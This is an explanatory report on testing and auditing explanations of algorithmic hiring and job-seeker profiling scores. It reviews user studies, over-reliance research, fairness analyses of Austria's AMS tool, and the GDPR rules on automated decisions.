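Checking more cases gives stronger evidence that errors are rare. If the developer checks 200 randomly chosen cases and finds no wrong directions, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 wrong letters among 10,000 candidates. The developer should sample cases near the threshold separately because errors there are most likely to affect a dispute.

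The employer should set the pass marks before looking at the results, and record them with the model version, the baseline, the number of samples and the seeds. If any of these except the seeds changes, the employer should run the tests again. If the directions of the contributions pass but their sizes fail, the employer can name the features that lowered the score in the letter but should leave out the points. If the directions fail too, the letter should include only the recorded values, the score, the threshold and changes tested on the model itself.

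## Test displays with job seekers, caseworkers and recruiters

Even if a chart passes every technical test, a recruiter may ignore it, a caseworker may misread it, and a job seeker may overlook the one figure that is wrong. Most studies of how people use explanations of job scores had between five and thirty participants. Some researchers asked participants which display they preferred, while others checked what participants understood or recorded what they decided. Preferences are the easiest to collect, but they are a poor guide to whether a display works.

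### What people ask for

For their co-design study, Schellingerhout and colleagues interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two hiring managers. Each spent about an hour looking at three explanations of why a matching system had paired a candidate with a vacancy. A text written by ChatGPT described the reasons, and a bar chart showed how much weight each item had in the model. A graph showed the connections as lines, for example from the candidate to an earlier type of job and from there to the vacancy.

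The candidates wanted a short, plainly worded text with the salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top. The recruiters also preferred text and wanted possible deal-breakers first. One liked longer texts because they offered more talking points for persuading a candidate or a company. The hiring managers preferred the graph, which they could take in at a glance. One said they would trust a model that performed well as long as the graph looked reasonable. A wrong explanation can also look reasonable, so it can easily mislead such a reader.

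Nobody in the study found the bar chart very useful, but it was very different from a chart like Ana's. Its bars stood for other candidates and vacancies, labelled with database numbers, and it had no negative values. The candidates said a chart of their own skills would be useful. An employer should therefore test a chart like Ana's before rejecting it, and put a sentence or two above it for readers who skip charts.

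*Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024), a larger study by the same team, mostly confirmed these preferences with 30 people, although the hiring managers were divided about the graph. Participants also asked for explanations that refer directly to the CV and the vacancy, such as "The vacancy requires two years of experience, which the candidate has."

Caseworkers in Estonia also chose text. Since 2020 they have used OTT, a random forest that predicts whether a client will find a job within 180 days and lists the factors behind the prediction. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop in which five caseworkers redesigned OTT's display on paper. They wanted to know why a client's chance was low or high, why the ten factors on the screen mattered, how the client could improve the prediction, and how OTT worked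 in general.

The participants worked in two groups, and both designed short texts that open in a pop-up window when a caseworker clicks on a factor. They chose text because they wanted to transfer it to the client's action plan with one click and because, they said, their software already showed them plenty of graphics. Caseworkers who see few graphics, or who don't write action plans, might choose differently.

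Some of the sentences they wrote would be risky to display. One says that a client without a driving licence in a rural area will find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces are within reach. OTT can learn that such clients find work less often, but it can't show that this is the reason. The caseworkers also wanted a suggestion beside each factor, such as getting a licence. Before displaying that suggestion, the service would need separate evidence that licences help, or it could label the suggestion as the caseworker's own advice.

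The caseworkers trusted OTT even though they didn't understand how it reached its results. Its predictions usually matched their own, and they had confidence in its developers. Yet they rarely used its output when talking to clients, and one said that a prediction she couldn't explain would make a bad impression. A survey that asked only about trust would have missed this problem. The workshop was limited because all five participants were women from one department, they worked alongside five researchers, and nobody tested the paper designs with clients.

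Estonia has since developed a successor, OTT2. According to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026), newer staff were more likely than experienced colleagues to use the first version, and the service concluded that it should have involved caseworkers earlier. It interviewed them from the start for OTT2. The new tool updates its assessment when, for example, a client completes a course or misses an appointment, and shows how the main factors have changed over time.

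The right baseline for explaining a change in a client's score is the client's own previous assessment. Ana's score, for example, falls from 37.8 to 36.6 after a month in which nothing changes except the time since her last job. A chart that compared her only with the average applicant would not make clear why her score fell.

The service planned a pilot, starting in April 2026, in which the roughly 20% of new job seekers with the lowest risk would no longer have to see a caseworker. Someone in that group who disagrees with the assessment may have nobody to explain it to them, so the service would need to test its explanations with job seekers as well.

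German caseworkers interviewed for *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* (Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) had similar wishes for a planned tool that recommends vacancies. They wanted to know where the recommendations came from, and wanted job seekers to know that the recommendations weren't binding. They also found the higher-ranked recommendations for two fictional job seekers plausible, but the study came from the team developing the tool, so the caseworkers may have been polite. Bauer and colleagues also describe a Swiss tool that never got beyond its pilot, despite some positive effects, because caseworkers doubted its accuracy and refused to use it.

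### What people understand

People can identify the most important feature in an explanation without understanding the whole explanation. This happened in the co-design study, so the researchers added a question to their interview guide: "How would you put the model's explanation into your own words?"

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task to test explanations of the Austrian AMS tool with 30 people. Five worked in employment services or similar institutions, and five were looking for work. All participants saw a flowchart that followed a fictional job seeker, Hannah, from registration to her final group. Ten read additional text on slides, ten listened to a researcher and could interrupt with questions, and ten clicked through an interactive web page.

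The participants then estimated the job prospects of three other people and judged whether the tool and the caseworker had treated them fairly. They also explained how the tool would handle a further case. Finally, they had to say why it gave different results to two similar job seekers, a woman with care duties and a man without.

The text group had the most difficulty. One reader, a car mechanic, said he had understood about half, then stopped partway through trying to explain the rest. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text. People who had talked to the researcher said more in their answers and more often related the tool to their own lives or questioned their own views.

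This is consistent with the recruiters' and caseworkers' preference for text, because they wanted a few sentences about one person, while Schmude and colleagues' readers had to learn how a whole tool worked. Participants also couldn't look at the explanation again during the tasks, and many forgot parts of it, whereas Ana can keep a letter.

The groups differed in more than format, which makes the advantage of dialogue less certain. According to the participant table, the average age was about 50 in the dialogue group, 33 in the text group and 34 in the interactive group. At least three of the five job seekers were in the dialogue group. Job seekers tended to respond with empathy for the people in the examples, and empathy was one of the six signs of understanding the researchers looked for. The dialogue group's answers may therefore reflect who was in it. People who talk more also have more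 chances to show such signs, even if some of what they say is wrong.

A researcher who knew the tool well explained it. The Estonian caseworkers could not have done the same with OTT, so an employment service that wants to rely on conversation to explain its tool has to train its staff first.

A fairness rating may also show only that a person agrees with the result. The mechanic called one of the tool's results fair because he had thought the same, which doesn't show that he understood how the tool had reached it.

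### Real explanations against random ones

Schellingerhout and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations improve decisions. Ten candidates each chose the best match from five vacancies, while ten recruiters and ten hiring managers each chose from five candidates. Everyone did the task twice, in varying order, once with real explanations and once with explanations in which random weights replaced the model's. Participants could use text, a bar chart and a graph.

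| Average result | Random explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0–3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time to decide | 366 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Transparency (1–10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1–10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1–10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

None of the differences was statistically significant in any of the three groups. The 7.12 may be the most useful figure for an employer. It shows that people can give an explanation with meaningless weights a good mark for transparency, so an employer learns very little from a score of 7 for its own display.

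Many participants took facts from the explanations, such as a candidate's work experience, and weighed those facts themselves rather than reading the text as an account of how the model had weighed them. Some said that work experience was the model's main argument even when the random version gave it below-average importance. This was easy to do because the texts differed only in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important".

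The real explanations sometimes led people to the wrong choice. In their graphs, a few connections had much thicker lines than the rest, and these lines led one participant to switch to the wrong candidate. The random graphs had lines of similar thickness, so people could more easily stick to their own judgement. The underlying model was only moderately accurate, and clearly showing what such a model relied on can also make its mistakes more persuasive.

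The study can't show that explanations have no effect. With ten people per group, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for a test like this to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the candidates' trust ratings, that is about 1.6 points, and the observed difference was 0.4. The analysis also treated each person's two results as if they came from different people, which makes small changes harder to detect.

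The design also made a difference less likely. Participants saw the same five options in both rounds, and only seven changed their choice. The random explanations mentioned the same facts as the real ones. Everyone was playing a role. The candidates had to choose a job for an invented person, and some found this hard when the CV came from an unfamiliar field. The "correct" answer came from records of a Chinese job platform, so a sensible choice could count as wrong.

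*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger experiment, from fraud detection. Three professional analysts reviewed real card transactions from an online retailer and could approve each one, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The experiment compared seven displays, with 500 transactions for each. One display showed only the transaction data, and another added the model's score. Three more added an explanation from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME. The last two had fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

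Adding the score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds. Adding a real explanation raised it to between 58 and 67 seconds, without reducing the money lost through wrong decisions. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones. The analysts were nevertheless sure of their decision more often with a real explanation (between 27% and 36% of the time) than with the score alone (24%).

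Without the score-only display, the researchers might have credited the explanations with time savings that came from the score. An earlier study with the same retailer had found that analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, and that adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the transactions in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts normally review. The study also counted every error equally, although letting a fraud through usually costs the retailer more than blocking an honest customer.

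With only three analysts, one person's habits could strongly affect the results. The analysts also saw the fake explanations last, when they may already have learned to ignore explanations. A recruiter's task also differs from theirs because nobody finds out how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), a Portuguese field study, found the same pattern. Explanations made people slightly more confident in their final decisions but had a negligible effect on their quality. Because this was a field study, role play can't explain the result. But people's trust in algorithms, their own rules of thumb and changing working conditions also affected how they used the model, so the effect of the explanations is hard to isolate.

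### Following the system and overriding it

The average quality of decisions can hide two opposite mistakes. People may follow a wrong recommendation, which researchers call over-reliance, or override a correct one. A good explanation would help them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations with a task in which people predict someone's occupation from a short biography. An AI system made a recommendation and showed what it was based on. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of content relevant to the occupation. These people suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than the others.

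The explanations changed how fair the system seemed, and perceived fairness was related to how readily people followed its recommendations. Employers therefore have reason to distrust high fairness ratings. If a model uses a hobby as a stand-in for gender, a chart that labels the feature "interests" may look fairer than one that labels it "gender", even though the recommendations are the same. Predicting occupations from biographies only loosely resembles recruitment, so the 4.5 points should not be applied to recruiters.

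People also follow biased recommendations when they choose candidates. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI or with a neutral system, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased system, they favoured whichever group it favoured. With a severely biased one, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

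Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed by them. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations could be 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about high- and low-status jobs. The test helps somewhat, but it is a step taken before people see the recommendation rather than a way of explaining it. The experiment varied the bias in the recommendations, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have protected people from that bias. The participants were also not filling real jobs, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might be more careful.

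HRD also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI for hiring said they don't reject anyone without human review. If reviewers follow the system this closely, their review protects candidates much less than readers might assume from that figure.

Research on the Swedish profiling tool shows that more overriding isn't necessarily better. Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Job seekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so they were assigned almost at random. Rambjer could therefore estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the tool.

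One of the agency's aims was to give programme places to the people least likely to find work without them. If caseworkers do this well, most of the people they leave to search on their own should find jobs. The share who did was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the tool. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool by this measure. Departures from the tool's recommendations also lowered overall employment.

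Poor predictions don't seem to explain the whole loss. When caseworkers rejected a recommendation for coaching because they thought the person had good job prospects, they were right more often than chance. Some caseworkers probably had other aims, such as giving a place to someone who wanted it. They had to record a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation for coaching, and in 86% of 3,161 cases they wrote it in their own words. Without a recorded reason, an employer can't tell whether a recruiter has found an error in the score or disagrees with what it measures.

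The study compared caseworkers with the tool and did not compare different explanations. It left out people under 25 and those who registered at local offices. The Swedish caseworkers saw no score, so they could not tell whether a person had just passed the threshold or was far above it. Another service could show half of its caseworkers the distance to the threshold and see whether they override the tool in more of the close cases and fewer of the clear ones.

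*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and reports experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. If people do choose this way, a display should make checking quick and worthwhile. A recruiter can compare "10 months since last job" with Ana's CV in a few seconds, but can't check "−7.4 points". Each contribution should therefore link to the line of the CV that the recorded value came from.

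Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend "healthy friction", meaning explanations that make readers stop and think. They suggest listing the strongest arguments for and against each match. The recruiter would then have to weigh Ana's missing skills against her experience instead of simply accepting a number. Their study didn't test such a display.

### Run the test

Ana's employer can use these studies to plan a better one. The new study should have recruiters choose whom to invite, as they do in their work. Past applications for closed vacancies are suitable because the recruiters' choices won't affect any current candidate. The recruiters should have their usual time limit and be able to open the CV or ask a colleague.

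Each recruiter should work with three displays in random order: the score and threshold alone, those two with the real explanation, and those two with a random explanation. They should get different applications with each display, because people who see the same list twice tend to keep their first choice. A fourth set of applications without any score would show whether the score itself helps.

The random explanation has to differ clearly from the real one. Shuffling Ana's four contributions would not be enough, since all four are negative. The random chart could instead show +3.0 points for skills, −2.4 for the time since her last job, −15.3 for experience and −7.4 for the commute. These also add up to −22.1, so the recruiter can't spot the fake by checking the total. The recruiters should agree beforehand to a test in which some displays are wrong, and the employer should tell them afterwards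 which ones.

Some recommendations also have to be provably wrong, so the employer should plant errors in the records. In one application, the software could miss a short contract that ended eight months ago, as in the earlier example. The CV would list the contract but the display would show "10 months since last job", so a careful recruiter could notice that the candidate should have passed. An employment service can also use old cases in which it knows who found work.

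The results need to include at least the rate at which recruiters follow correct recommendations and the rate at which they override wrong ones. These invented results for 100 applications, ten of which had a wrong recommendation, show why both are needed.

| Display | Correct recommendations followed (of 90) | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 10) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
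| Score and threshold only | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| Explanation that reassures | 87 | 1 | 88 |
| Explanation that raises doubts | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Explanation that helps find errors | 81 | 6 | 87 |

The reassuring explanation produces the most right decisions because the system is usually right, but recruiters who use it accept nine of the ten wrong recommendations. An employer that keeps recruiters in the process to catch errors should prefer the last display. The doubtful recruiters override both correct and wrong recommendations ten percentage points more often than they do with the score alone, so the explanation has made them more sceptical without helping them identify the wrong ones.

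A convincing test needs many applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 50% in the share of errors caught, an employer needs about 93 wrong recommendations for each display. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, that takes about 930 applications per display. The employer needs even more if some recruiters are much more careful than others, because decisions by the same recruiter are then not independent. Making a quarter of the recommendations wrong reduces the number to about 372, but recruiters who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. A small employer could ask its software supplier to run the test with several customers' recruiters.

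Job seekers need a different test, because their task is to understand the decision and correct or contest it. Participants should include people who are actually looking for work, and some who find official letters hard to read. Where possible, they should get a score for their own CV and a vacancy they might apply for. They should keep the letter while they answer questions such as these:

- Why did the employer not invite you?
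- Which facts about you did the software use, and is any of them wrong?
- Would a shorter commute have been enough?
- Would you pass next time if you spent five months learning one more skill?

For Ana, the last answer is no, because the extra months would leave her score at 38.9. The employer can calculate the right answers from its model, so it doesn't have to rely on people saying that they understood. It could also plant a mistake in the letter, with participants' agreement, to see how many people notice it and know whom to tell.

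Caseworkers should explain a score to a job seeker in conversation, and a researcher should then question the job seeker. This tests the caseworker's understanding and the display together. It would also show whether caseworkers add causes that aren't in the model, as with the "because" in the Estonian example.

The employer should record decision times, the reasons for overrides and any differences in how recruiters treat equally qualified candidates from different groups. It can also ask about trust and confidence, but should compare the answers with what people did when the system was wrong, because a display that raises confidence without helping people catch more errors makes matters worse. The employer should decide before the test which results would lead it to adopt a display.

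If the real explanation does well, the next step is a trial in live work, where some offices or teams see the explanation and others see only the score and threshold. Nobody should use random explanations for live applications. If recruiters catch no more errors with the real chart than with the random one, the employer should remove the chart from their screens and keep the recorded values with links to the CV. Ana's letter should change only if the test with job seekers shows it needs to.

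## Check separately whether the score is valid and fair

A score can be bad even if the chart explaining it is faithful and recruiters understand the chart and use it well. An employer needs facts from outside the model, such as how well the people it hired performed in the job, to check whether the score measures the right thing or treats groups fairly.

### What the score predicts

Developers can't measure suitability directly, so they train the model on something they can record, which may not reflect suitability. Huang and Grote mention two examples, in which developers used health costs as a measure of health needs and a school's past results to predict individual pupils' grades.

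The recruiters whose choices trained Ana's model may have disliked long gaps even if people with gaps work as well as anyone else. Her chart would still correctly show −7.4 points for her ten-month gap. The weight and the chart could be exactly the same if the model had learned from job performance and gaps did predict poor work. A contribution chart therefore can't show whether gaps predict poor work or recruiters just disliked them.

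A validation study can test whether the score predicts job performance. Suppose an employer has hired 100 people through the system and checks after a year how many do the job well. Of the 50 who scored between 40 and 55, 30 do well, and of the 50 who scored higher, 31 do. The score has hardly separated good workers from poor ones, although with so few people the true difference could be from 17 points in favour of the lower scorers to 21 points in favour of the higher scorers. The measure of performance also needs care, because supervisors may share the recruiters' prejudices.

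These 100 people all passed the threshold, so the study provides no evidence about candidates like Ana. To get that evidence, the employer would have to interview some people below the threshold and hire the good ones. The draw among near-ties described earlier would supply a few such cases.

Employment services usually predict a return to work, which they can observe, but this target is also incomplete. The Austrian AMS tool, for instance, counted any unsubsidised job as a success. Its predictions came from records of people the service had already been helping, so a low predicted chance of work didn't show whether training would raise that chance.

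Good accuracy can even be a bad sign. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* points out that the AMS would have made its predictions less accurate by helping people with low scores into work. If 85 of 100 people in the low group stay out of lasting work, the tool is right about 85% of them. If a new programme gets another 20 of them into lasting work, the tool is right about only 65%, even though the service has helped more people.

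### A zero for gender

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for Ana's vacancy. All have 70% of the required skills, five years of experience and a 25-minute commute, and they differ only in the time since their last job. More women than men have been away from work for two years, perhaps to look after children. The model has no gender feature, and the threshold is 40.

| | Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
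| 4 months since last job | 59.9 | 60 | 90 |
| 24 months since last job | 35.4 | 40 | 10 |
| Shortlisted | | 60% | 90% |
| Contribution of gender | | 0 | 0 |

Explanations can look harmless even when the model discriminates. Here, women's shortlisting rate is two thirds of men's, well below the four-fifths mark, yet gender's contribution of zero is correct for all 200 people. A woman with a two-year gap gets the same score as a man with a two-year gap, so the counterfactual "you would have passed if you had been a man" is false for each of the 40 women.

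Whether the gap is a fair reason to reject people depends on how well they would have done the job. If 70% of applicants could do the job well regardless of their gap, the threshold excludes 28 of the 70 suitable women (40%) and 7 of the 70 suitable men (10%). If only 20% of those with long gaps could do it well, compared with 70% of the others, it excludes 8 of 50 suitable women (16%) and 2 of 65 suitable men (3%). The shortlisting rates and the charts are the same in both cases.

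Part-time work can have the same effect. If the software converts experience into full-time years, a woman who worked half-time for eight years gets credit for four, and her log-odds fall by 0.8. The bar would be labelled "4 years of experience", and few readers would connect that to gender.

An auditor can look for such stand-ins by trying to guess the protected feature from the others. Here, guessing "woman" for everyone with a long gap is right for 40 of 50 people. The auditor could also use the kind of chart that can assign a contribution to a feature the model doesn't use, as with Ana's age earlier. For women, it would show a negative bar for gender.

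It can be hard to tell from a feature's name that it stands in for another characteristic. The AMS tool had a feature for the regional labour market, based on how many people in an employment office's area became unemployed and how many found work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* warns that this feature could stand in for ethnic minority status where minorities live in disadvantaged areas.

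### Women and carers in the Austrian tool

The AMS tool used gender openly. Its published regression deducted 0.14 for women and included a further deduction for care duties, which applied only to women. According to Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, the service released only two of its 96 models. These were enough to start a public dispute.

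In AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, the service's chairman defended the weights by arguing that they only described what the records showed. He said that in most situations women found work less often than comparable men, and that care duties affected unemployed women's chances but not unemployed men's. He also dismissed the objection that the model compared everyone with young Austrian men, and on this point he was right, because choosing another comparison group changes the weights but leaves every score the same.

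His best argument was that a deduction didn't necessarily mean less help. Women were over-represented in the middle group, which was to get the most support, and under-represented in the other two. Among the long-term unemployed, the models added to women's scores. He conceded that indirect unequal treatment was possible in the funding of support measures, but thought that special programmes and reserved budgets kept the risk small.

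One of those safeguards, a commitment to spend half of the AMS's resources on women, was already changing. Kayser-Bril reports that Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, cited it in response to critics. But the chairman's letter, written some months earlier, says that women's share would not necessarily stay at 50%, because the minister had changed the targets.

Critics could accept the numbers and still object to how they are used. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* argues that the weights largely reflect how employers hire, but the tool presents them as characteristics of the job seeker. The service was allowed to collect data on employers' recruiting but used none of it in the tool. A single weight for all women also ignores the sectors in which employers prefer them. If a group's low scores bring it less help, fewer of its members find work, and the next version of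 the model gives the group an even lower weight. Two legal scholars told Kayser-Bril that the deductions would be hard to justify, and one said that caseworkers' freedom to overrule the tool would be no defence.

*Bias does not equal bias* uses the AMS tool as a case study to examine whether a system measures what its makers want to measure and, if it doesn't, whether the cause is social inequality or a conceptual error. The chairman mostly defended the tool as a correct measure of the chance of finding work. The critics were asking whether that chance should decide who gets help, which can't be determined from the model's coefficients.

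Error rates by gender would have been more useful to both sides. The letter reports how often the tool's predictions came true, but rejects the usual distinction between false positives and false negatives as meaningless for this tool. Without that distinction, nobody could tell whether women who needed help were more likely than men to be placed in the high group, which received little help.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, were the first to calculate such figures. They applied the coefficients for young adults to data on 678 Viennese job seekers under 25, and tested the results on 30% of them. Although the public had argued about a deduction for women, being a woman added 0.20 to the score in this model. Care duties subtracted 1.05, but only for women. Women in the test data were 9 percentage points more likely than men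 to find three months' work within seven months. The model exaggerated this difference, putting women in the high group 19 points more often than men. Among people who did not find such work, the gap was also 19 points, so the model put women at a disadvantage by wrongly classing them as needing little help more often than men.

The result is fragile. The published rates imply that only about 19 of some 200 people in the test were in the high group, about 17 of them women. The researchers also had to use the published regression in place of the actual system, and counted any woman with a child as having care duties. According to the AMS letter, a rule placed people under 25 in the middle group. If so, these errors would not have reduced the support those people received.

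Achterhold and colleagues then adjusted the predictions separately for women and men. This cut the 19-point difference in wrong "high" ratings to 4 points and lowered accuracy from 67% to 64%. But the model then wrongly put 11% of all those without work in the high group, up from 7%. The adjustment also required each person's gender, so deleting gender from the records would have made it impossible.

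The 2025 court ruling in the service's favour depended on whether advisers really made the decisions, so it didn't settle whether the weights were fair. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training. A researcher would have to follow up what happened to women and carers in that group to find out whether the exclusion harmed them. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all data related to the tool, so the researcher would first have to reconstruct the scores.

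### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Ana may care less about how the system treats groups than about whether it was wrong to reject her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods can't show this. They compare the decision an employer makes with the one the candidate's features warrant:

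warranted: shortlist if p(x) > t

actual: shortlist if p̂(x̃) > t

Here x stands for the candidate's true features and x̃ for the recorded ones. p is the true share of suitable people among candidates with those features, p̂ is the model's estimate of it, and t is the threshold. If Ana can show that the two decisions differ, the employer has a reason to reverse its own, even by its own standards. (A warranted decision can still turn out badly, since a candidate with a 90% chance of being suitable may be one of the other 10%.)

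In a counterfactual comparison, Ana scores 37.8 and fails, while an otherwise identical candidate with a 25-minute commute scores 40.1 and passes. If the five-minute difference shouldn't matter, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the mistake may be that the other candidate passed.

LIME has a similar limit. Even if a reader is right to disagree with its explanation, the disagreement proves only that the model is wrong about this person or someone similar. Suppose a more flexible model gives Ana 37.8 but gives 36 to someone with an extra year of experience, and LIME shows that experience lowers the score. If experience really helps, the model has made a mistake near Ana, but her own score may be exactly right and the other person's too low. Freiesleben and colleagues prove such results for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision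 stays the same.

The proofs are convincing, but they concern the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. A nearby error could provide that evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such errors can be a starting point.

An explanation can also lead a person to better evidence. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his risk would have been lower if he weren't vegan, probably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. Without the counterfactual, he might not have known that his diagnosis mattered, though he also needed medical knowledge that many people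 lack. The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

The more serious limit for hiring is that the argument uses the employer's own aims as the standard for judging a decision. If the aim is to predict recruiters' choices and the recruiters marked down mothers, a model that reproduces their choices perfectly makes no mistake given that aim. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside and acknowledge that biased data make "correct" predictions a doubtful standard. A counterfactual like the earlier one about Kenji's race would be grounds for a challenge even if the prediction was accurate.

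They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The most straightforward is a wrong recorded value, such as a short contract missing from Ana's record. If correcting it raises her score above the threshold, the employer can uphold the rejection only by questioning its own model.

Disagreement between equally good models is a good reason for a recruiter to read an application, but it is weak evidence that a rejection was wrong. Suppose 23 of 100 such models would shortlist Ana. If she should pass, 77 of them are wrong, and if she should fail, 23 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 23% chance of being wrong about her. That figure measures how reliable the employer's way of choosing a model is in her case. It isn't the chance that her rejection is wrong, because the employer's model may be one of those that got her right. Agreement proves little either,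 since all 100 models may have learned from the same biased choices.

The remaining kind is information the model never received, such as a reference from a manager for whom Ana did very similar work. The model can't calculate what the reference is worth, so Ana has to persuade a person. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that people should be able to compare their treatment with that of similar applicants. Ana can't do that from her own chart, however detailed.

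### Evidence to collect alongside the explanation

Huang and Grote argue that a model's developers and users should have to show that it is reliable, because candidates lack the data and expertise. Ana's employer therefore needs to collect the following.

| Question | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score predict good work? | Validation study comparing scores with later performance | It covers only the people hired |
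| Who gets through? | Shortlisting rates by group for each vacancy | Equal rates can hide unequal errors |
| Which suitable people does the threshold exclude? | Error rates by group | The employer must learn how some low scorers would have worked |
| Does a sign of group membership change the score? | Paired applications that differ only in that sign | They miss stand-ins that are the same in both versions |
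| What happened to people afterwards? | Follow-up of those selected and those refused | Any help they received affects the result |

Paired applications work well for language models that are given names, as the earlier experiments on CVs showed, but they would not reveal the problem in the example of the 200 applicants. Changing "Anna" to "Anton" leaves every score the same because the name is not an input to the model. Changing the gap from 4 to 24 months lowers the score by about 24 points for both names. The employer needs the shortlisting rates to see that the penalty for gaps mostly affects women.

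An employer needs about 1,500 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shortlisting rates of 55% and 60%. A small employer will rarely have that many for one vacancy, so it should ask its supplier for pooled results from several customers. Pooling can hide problems, as seen in the pymetrics records, so the supplier should also report the results for each type of job.

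Huang and Grote note that a model can perform similarly across groups and still reject one person because of race, and that it can harm a group without harming every member. The employer therefore has to examine individual complaints even when the group results are good. It can publish the group results in a model card, a short document about a model's performance and limits, and mention the card in the letter.

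Explanations help the employer decide what to check. A list of recorded values lets candidates find errors that no group statistic would reveal. A contribution chart can expose a suspect feature, as the published weights did in Austria. In the example of the 200 applicants, the long bar for months since the last job would give an auditor reason to compare women's and men's employment gaps. The employer could then train a model without that feature and follow up the people it selects. If they do the job as well as those the current model selects, and more women reach the shortlist, the employer has no good reason to keep the feature in the score.

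## Meet the legal duties to explain

The information Ana's employer must legally give her depends on where she applied and how much the score determined the outcome. In the European Union, she has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which governs AI systems. In the United States, her rights depend largely on the state or city.

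### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Hiring decisions can meet this test, because the regulation's introductory text gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

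The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a recruiter approve every rejection with a click. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, a German credit agency had calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank employee had then refused the loan, so each company could deny having made a solely automated decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the court left it to the German judges to establish whether the score had played a determining role in that case.

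The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning could also apply to hiring. If employers rejected nearly everyone whom a supplier like pymetrics marked "do not recommend", the supplier's score might count as the decision, and the supplier might then owe applicants an explanation. An employer that says its recruiters decide should therefore keep evidence of what they do, such as how many low-scoring applications they open and how often they invite someone against the recommendation.

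This question was central to the long dispute over the Austrian AMS tool. The Federal Administrative Court first ruled for the employment service in December 2020, but the Higher Administrative Court ordered a new assessment. In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court held that the tool did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers could use additional information to override it. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, although Eurofound notes that the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

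The service won too late to save the project. It had planned to introduce the tool nationwide at the start of 2021. But the authority's ban also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the service had to delete work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT.

Other services should be careful about relying on this judgment. The court had no evidence from nationwide use of how often advisers would have overridden the tool, and people often follow a recommendation they are free to reject. A service that makes caseworkers ask a committee before overriding the tool, as the Swedish service did in 2022, would find it harder to argue that its caseworkers have full authority.

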